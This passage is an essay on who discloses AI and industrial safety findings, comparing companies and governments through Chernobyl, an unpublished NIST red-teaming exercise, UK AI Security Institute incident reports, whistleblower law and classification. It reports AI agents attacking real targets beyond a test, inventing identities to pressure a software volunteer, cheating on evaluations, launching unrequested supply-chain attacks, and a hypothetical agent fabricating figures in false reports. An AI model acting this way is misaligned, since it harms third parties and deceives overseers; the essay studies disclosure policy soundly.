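- In late 1983 engineers starting up new reactors at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and at Chernobyl found by experiment that lowering the rods could speed up the reaction. The Chernobyl reactor was Unit 4, the one that later exploded.
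- That December the Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the science behind the reactor, warned that closer analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations.
- In February 1984 the designers told every plant with such a reactor that they intended to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely. They never imposed the limit.

The operators at Chernobyl knew about the 15-rod rule, but they thought its purpose was to keep the power evenly spread. Nobody had explained that breaking it could make the shutdown button increase the reactor's power. They also didn't know the real causes of the Leningrad accident. The Leningrad plant belonged to the ministry that ran the nuclear weapons programme, while Chernobyl belonged to the ministry of power, and little information passed between the organisations that operated the plants.

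Only part of this was suppression. The false official cause of the Leningrad accident comes closest, while the unenforced limit of 1984 looks more like negligence, since the designers did announce it. According to INSAG-7, many people believed the dangerous conditions would never occur, and the commission concluded the designers had not worked out how bad the consequences could be. No single gatekeeper controlled the information, because at least two institutes and a ministry knew of serious faults. The regulator might have forced them to act, but it was only three years old and belonged to the same state authorities that built the plants and sold their electricity.

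It is harder to excuse the Soviet experts for not telling the Vienna meeting in August about the rods' fault. Within about six weeks of the explosion, officials had already announced changes to how far operators could withdraw the rods. The experts first acknowledged the fault in 1987, apparently after Western analysts had suggested it in public. Those analysts had tried to reproduce the power surge from the data released in Vienna, found that the known causes were too weak, and looked for another one.

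Other outsiders were less sceptical. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, Western nuclear professionals endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error, wanting to reassure people at home. An independent source is less useful if it has its own reason to prefer the official account.

INSAG-7 still faults the operators, calling it reprehensible that the staff changed the test on the spot while the reactor was in an unplanned condition. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, who went to prison over the accident, disputed the revised report too. He wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that in 1987 he had pointed out one of its technical errors to the head of the IAEA. He had an obvious interest in how the accident was explained, but so did the Soviet designers who had supplied the first explanation.

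### The exercise that NIST did not report

The best-known AI case is much smaller. In October 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, held a red-teaming exercise, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. About 40 researchers spent two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, attacking four products, including Meta's Llama language model and a tool for making video avatars. Humane Intelligence, an AI safety organisation, helped run the event.

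The researchers found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards. *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, The Decoder's summary of an August 2025 Wired investigation, gives examples. Llama explained how to join terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati, and other systems leaked personal data or gave advice on cyberattacks. The exercise also tested NIST's own guidance on AI risks, and participants found some of its categories too vague to use, so the results were a little embarrassing for the agency as well as the companies.

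NIST never published the report. One of the participants confirms this in a short post called *unofficial publication*, adding that it was January 2025 and that readers can draw their own conclusions. Donald Trump returned to the presidency that month. Wired's sources said that NIST had held back several AI documents for fear of clashing with the new administration. A former NIST staff member said that publication had been very difficult even under President Biden, and compared the situation to research on climate change and tobacco.

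All the sources who gave this explanation were anonymous, and neither NIST nor the Commerce Department commented. The sources may be right, since people inside the agency would know, but they don't entirely agree. One participant suspected hostility to work on diversity, while another theory was that the government had turned its attention to weapons of mass destruction. The timing is also consistent with the staff running out of time and their successors having other priorities. In July 2025 the new administration called for exactly this kind of red-teaming in its AI plan, although it also wanted NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance.

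If the sources are right, officials held back the report without being ordered to, because they guessed that their next superiors would dislike it. Similarly, an engineer who has had two proposals rejected may not write a third. Whatever the reason the report was held back, the companies knew more than the public because their representatives had been present. The public knows about the 139 exploits only because some of the people involved spoke to a journalist.

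### What the British and American institutes publish

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems. AISI was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents had instead targeted real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it, but the volunteer refused.

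AISI named the models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running with OpenAI's usual filters against cyberattacks switched off, took the other two. Unauthorised actions occurred in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs and 1 of 35 Sol runs. However, most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so these rates are a poor guide to how often such actions would happen again.

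The institute also disclosed its own mistakes. It had given the agents open internet access, had not reconsidered that decision quickly enough as models improved, and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. In some runs, a faulty instruction led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, a week after its staff discovered it, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) appeared the same day. AISI also said it planned an outside review by METR, and in October it followed up with an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

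This is good evidence that a government body can publish findings that embarrass both its partners and itself. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because AISI could hardly have kept the whole incident secret. The malicious code was on a public website, at least one volunteer had seen it, and GitHub, which hosts the site, had to help remove it. But outsiders could not have discovered the number of runs, the faulty instruction or the missing monitor on their own.

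Other reports came out with less outside pressure. In July AISI reported that every model it tested sometimes cheated in its cyber evaluations. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) puts GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate at 12.6%. In September AISI published the results of a simulated test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks that nobody had asked for. These attacks tamper with software that other people build into their own. According to AISI, Astra carried them out more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

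*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software security company Socket, also describes a different simulation, in which Astra received fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol (34 against 73, across 54,218 tasks). This result and the one from the first test may well both be correct, since a model can behave better in general and worse in one respect. Someone who had read only one of them would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other.

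The US counterpart to AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It has also published results, including *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. NIST therefore has no general objection to publishing attacks on AI systems, so it seems more likely that the 2024 report is missing because of a decision specific to that report or that moment.

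It is less clear what either institute is allowed to publish. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Under these, the institute gets access to major new models before and after release, does research with the companies, and advises them on possible safety improvements. The announcement doesn't mention publication. Anthropic and OpenAI give AISI access to their models voluntarily, and in 2024 AISI said it would publish selected results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national security material. On its website, AISI promises to share "many" of its tools and findings.

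The agreements evidently don't forbid publication, since late in 2024 the two institutes published joint reports on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model that they had tested before release. Both reports came out after the models did. But outsiders can't tell whether a company is allowed to delay a report or ask for a change, or how many tests never led to a report. A public list of every model an institute has tested, with the date and subject of each test, would let outsiders count the unreported tests without revealing any secrets.

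### Company and state compared

| | Company | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons to withhold | Sales, lawsuits and launch dates | Political embarrassment, support for domestic industry, national security |
| Legal grounds | Trade secrets, attorney-client privilege, contracts | Classification, confidentiality of internal advice, and the trade secrets of companies |
| Who can force disclosure | Courts, regulators and legislatures | Courts, inspectors general, legislatures, and anyone who files an information request |
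| Staff who speak out | Little protection if they go to the press | Often more protection, but almost none for publishing classified material |
| Rival sources | Anyone who can use the released product | The company concerned and other countries' institutes, but perhaps nobody for a secret system |

A company's reasons for withholding a finding are fairly predictable, because it nearly always wants to sell the product, but a government's can change with an election. The 139 exploits were what NIST had hoped to find in October 2024, but by January, if Wired's sources are right, they had become a risk to the agency. Governments may also be eager to publish bad news about other countries' products. In September 2025 CAISI reported security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the US commerce secretary used the results to praise American AI. The report may have been accurate,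 but it doesn't show that CAISI would publish an equally damaging one about an American company.

Both institutes belong to departments that also promote their countries' AI industries. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear reactors. Partly for this reason, Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

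### Secrecy and how to overcome it

Companies protect findings mainly with trade secrecy, contracts and legal privilege. A government can classify a finding, which can make unauthorised disclosure a crime. A 2009 US executive order forbids officials from classifying information to conceal errors or prevent embarrassment. But only people with security clearance can see a classified finding, so only they can object that it should not be secret.

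The leading American court decision on this kind of secrecy, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), arose from the 1948 crash of a B-29 bomber that was testing secret equipment. The crash killed nine people, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government and asked for the accident report, but the Air Force refused to release it on security grounds. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. When the report became available decades later, it described an engine fire and missing heat shields but gave no details of the secret equipment. A federal appeals court still found no fraud, since the Air Force might honestly have feared revealing other facts about the flight. In the Meta case, by contrast, the judge read the disputed chats before ruling on them.

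Unclassified findings are, in principle, easier to get from a government than from a company. Anyone can file a freedom of information request without suing, whereas a company doesn't have to answer a stranger's request. American agencies can withhold internal advice that officials wrote before a decision, but this exemption usually doesn't cover plain facts. A list of the 139 exploits might therefore be easier to obtain than a draft of NIST's conclusions. Agencies can also withhold business information that a company gave them in confidence, so when a company shows a finding to a government evaluator, the public may be denied both the company's trade secrets and the agency's internal advice.

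Officials also answer to legislatures, which can demand documents, and to inspectors general, who can investigate an agency from within. But the president can dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. A court may still force an agency to disclose information, but it is harder to sue the American government for deciding not to warn people, because the law protects officials' policy judgements from many claims for damages.

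### What public employees may say

US government staff have a right that company staff lack, because the First Amendment limits what the government can do to people for speaking but doesn't bind private employers. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. Richard Ceballos, a deputy district attorney in Los Angeles, had written a memo saying that a police officer's sworn statement contained serious misrepresentations, and had recommended dropping the prosecution. He later claimed that his superiors had punished him for the memo.

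Suppose the engineer who tested the accounting agent worked for a public institute. Under this ruling, the First Amendment would not protect his memo on the 39 false reports, because writing it would be part of his job. If he wrote to a newspaper as a citizen, he would have some protection, depending on how a court weighed his interest in speaking against his employer's interest in running an efficient office. The majority argued that employers need control over work they have paid for, and that other laws protect whistleblowers. Both points are reasonable, but the ruling gives internal warnings the least constitutional protection, even though they are the most likely to reach someone who can act on them.

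Federal whistleblower law fills much of this gap. It protects staff who disclose what they reasonably believe is evidence of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They may disclose it to a journalist unless it is classified or a statute forbids its release. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter that the government was cancelling marshal coverage of some overnight flights. The court held that an agency regulation forbidding the disclosure could not remove his legal protection. California's AI law does not give an engineer at an AI company the same right to go to a journalist, because it covers only reports to officials and certain colleagues. A federal evaluator's protection would be less secure if her warning included trade secrets, because a criminal statute forbids federal staff to disclose them.

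These rights depend on officials to enforce them. In February 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the office that investigates retaliation against federal whistleblowers. For much of that year, the board that decides whistleblowers' cases had too few members to issue most final decisions. British civil servants, including AISI's staff, have weaker protection if they go to the press. They must meet strict conditions, and the law doesn't protect a disclosure that is itself a crime.

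### Scientific-integrity policies

Many American agencies also have scientific-integrity policies, which forbid officials to suppress or alter research for political reasons and let staff file complaints when this happens. Companies have nothing quite like them. The policies most resemble a dissent procedure, but they cover interference rather than disagreement.

A case at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which like NIST is part of the Commerce Department, shows how such a policy can work. In September 2019 Trump said that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama, and the local weather office told the public that it did not. Five days later NOAA issued an unsigned statement criticising its own forecasters. An independent panel concluded in 2020 that Neil Jacobs, NOAA's acting head, and a senior communications official had broken the agency's integrity policy. Neither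 was punished, and in 2025 the Senate confirmed Jacobs as head of NOAA. The policy led to a public judgement, which is more than most company researchers could expect, but it did little to deter other officials from breaking it.

The Biden administration strengthened these policies from 2021 and issued a model policy for agencies to follow. In May 2025 Trump's executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* required agencies to undo the Biden-era changes while they wrote new rules. The order's principles include making science reproducible, being open about errors and uncertainty, and treating negative results as useful, all of which would help with safety findings. The White House said the order would restore trust after years of research that nobody could replicate.

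Critics were more worried about who would apply these principles. Under the order, each agency head chooses a senior appointee to oversee complaints and correct scientific information. That person could be fair, but might also hold back a warning by demanding more certainty. Similarly, at OpenAI, the chief executive appoints the group that reviews a model's dangers. Even a strong integrity policy usually leaves another gap, because it forbids improper interference but sets no deadline for the agency to publish.

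### Where courts and the press are not independent

The comparison so far assumes that a judge can rule against the government and a newspaper can print what an official says in private. Where neither can, it matters much less whether a company or a ministry holds the finding, because the ministry can protect the company or stop it from publishing.

In China's 2008 milk scandal, the dairy company Sanlu learned that its baby formula contained melamine, an industrial chemical that damages the kidneys. On 2 August, six days before the Beijing Olympics opened, Sanlu told the city government of Shijiazhuang and asked for help in controlling the press. The city did not tell the provincial government until 9 September. Fonterra, a New Zealand dairy company that owned 43% of Sanlu, bypassed both gatekeepers by telling its own government, which contacted the central government in Beijing. By official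 count, six babies died and about 300,000 fell ill.

Foreigners also helped to expose the fault in Chernobyl's control rods. In both cases, the people who forced the issue were beyond the control of the officials who wanted silence. Outsiders may find it harder to expose faults in AI. Nuclear physicists abroad could calculate what the rods would do, and parents could see that their children were ill, but nobody can work out from first principles how an unreleased model behaves. Foreign institutes could do more with models that outsiders can use. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found it less capable at cyberattacks than the leading American models.

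### Would moving the tests to government help?

If a public institute did the testing instead of AI companies, it would avoid a conflict of interest, because its staff would not depend on a successful launch. A legislature could also give it the power to demand access. But whether the change helps depends on whether the institute replaces the company's route for getting findings to the public, adds another, or becomes one more office that has to agree to their release.

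Suppose a company would publish 50% of its unfavourable findings and an institute would publish 60%. If the institute replaces the company, the public receives 60%, a small improvement. If either can publish alone and they decide independently, the public receives 80% (1 − 0.5 × 0.4). If both have to agree, it receives 30%. The figures are invented, but the order would be the same for any two imperfect gatekeepers who decide independently. Moving findings into government therefore reduces what the public receives if the company keeps its veto and officials gain a second one.

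Companies and governments are not always independent of each other. A government that is relying on a company for investment, or for an advantage over a foreign rival, may want the launch as much as the company does. If the institute holds back only findings that the company would also hold back, the public receives 60% even when either can publish alone. Joint reports by two governments have the same problem, because both governments have to accept the wording. Two separate reports would be less convenient but harder to suppress.

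The Soviet Union is the extreme case of putting everything under state control. Public ownership removed the profit motive from its nuclear industry but left production targets, and the commission found that managers put electricity production ahead of safety when the two conflicted.

A government can commit itself to publishing findings more firmly than a company can, as it does with official statistics. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics announces in advance when it will publish its monthly employment figures, so officials can't quietly delay bad ones. On 1 August 2025 it published weak figures and large downward revisions. Trump dismissed the bureau's head the same day, claiming without evidence that the figures were rigged. The schedule ensured that the figures were published but didn't protect the person responsible for them, so a safety institute would need both fixed publication dates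 and a director whom ministers can't easily dismiss.

The strongest arrangement is probably for the company to keep testing while the institute tests separately, with each free to publish its conclusions without the other's consent. The institute should have a legal right to access the model, because if the company could refuse access, the institute would have the same reason as a private evaluator to avoid offending it. The institute would still need to withhold working instructions for an attack, and the company should have a short time to identify trade secrets before publication.

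### One finding on three routes

Suppose that, six weeks before the launch, somebody in charge would prefer not to hear about the accounting agent's 39 false reports.

The head of research can keep the report from the release meeting. Unless a law or contract allows it, the engineer can't take the report outside the company without risking his job. But once the agent is on sale, any accountant can repeat the test with a missing file, and if a client loses money and sues, a court can order the company to hand over the logs. The problem is therefore likely to become public eventually, but too late to protect the first customers.

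Now suppose that a public institute in Britain makes the same finding before the launch. The company sees a draft, and its lawyers object that the test tasks are confidential. In the same week, a minister is due to open the company's new London office, and the minister's advisers ask the institute to wait. Neither the company nor the government has forbidden publication. A journalist who has heard a rumour files an information request. The department has 20 working days to answer, which is four of the six weeks, and may then reply that it intends to publish the results later. A parliamentary committee could question the institute's director in public about the delay, but only if someone tells the committee about it. The company also has the finding, so its own staff may still raise it at the release meeting.

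In the third case, the company and an American intelligence agency are adapting the agent to check payments to secret contractors. The test tasks reveal who those contractors are, so the agency classifies the whole report. The engineer can't take it to METR or a newspaper, and he can show it to the company's directors only if they have clearance and a reason to see it. He may be able to go to an inspector general or one of the intelligence committees in Congress, which can read the report but can't freely publish it. No customer can repeat the test, because the adapted agent is never for sale.

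Meanwhile, the company launches the ordinary version for accountants with the same flaw. The people deciding on the release may not know about the secret test, and those who do may believe they are not allowed to mention it. This is worse than either of the other cases, because disclosing the finding requires the consent of two organisations and few people could discover it independently.

Most of the damage is avoidable. The contractors' names are secret, but the finding that "the agent made up figures in 39 of 60 tasks with a missing file" reveals nothing about them. American rules already require officials to mark each paragraph of a classified document as secret or not. The agency could put the conclusion in an unclassified paragraph, and the project's contract could require the agency to send any such paragraph to the company's board and the public institute within a few days. An official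 who wanted to keep the number secret would then have to explain what an enemy could learn from it.
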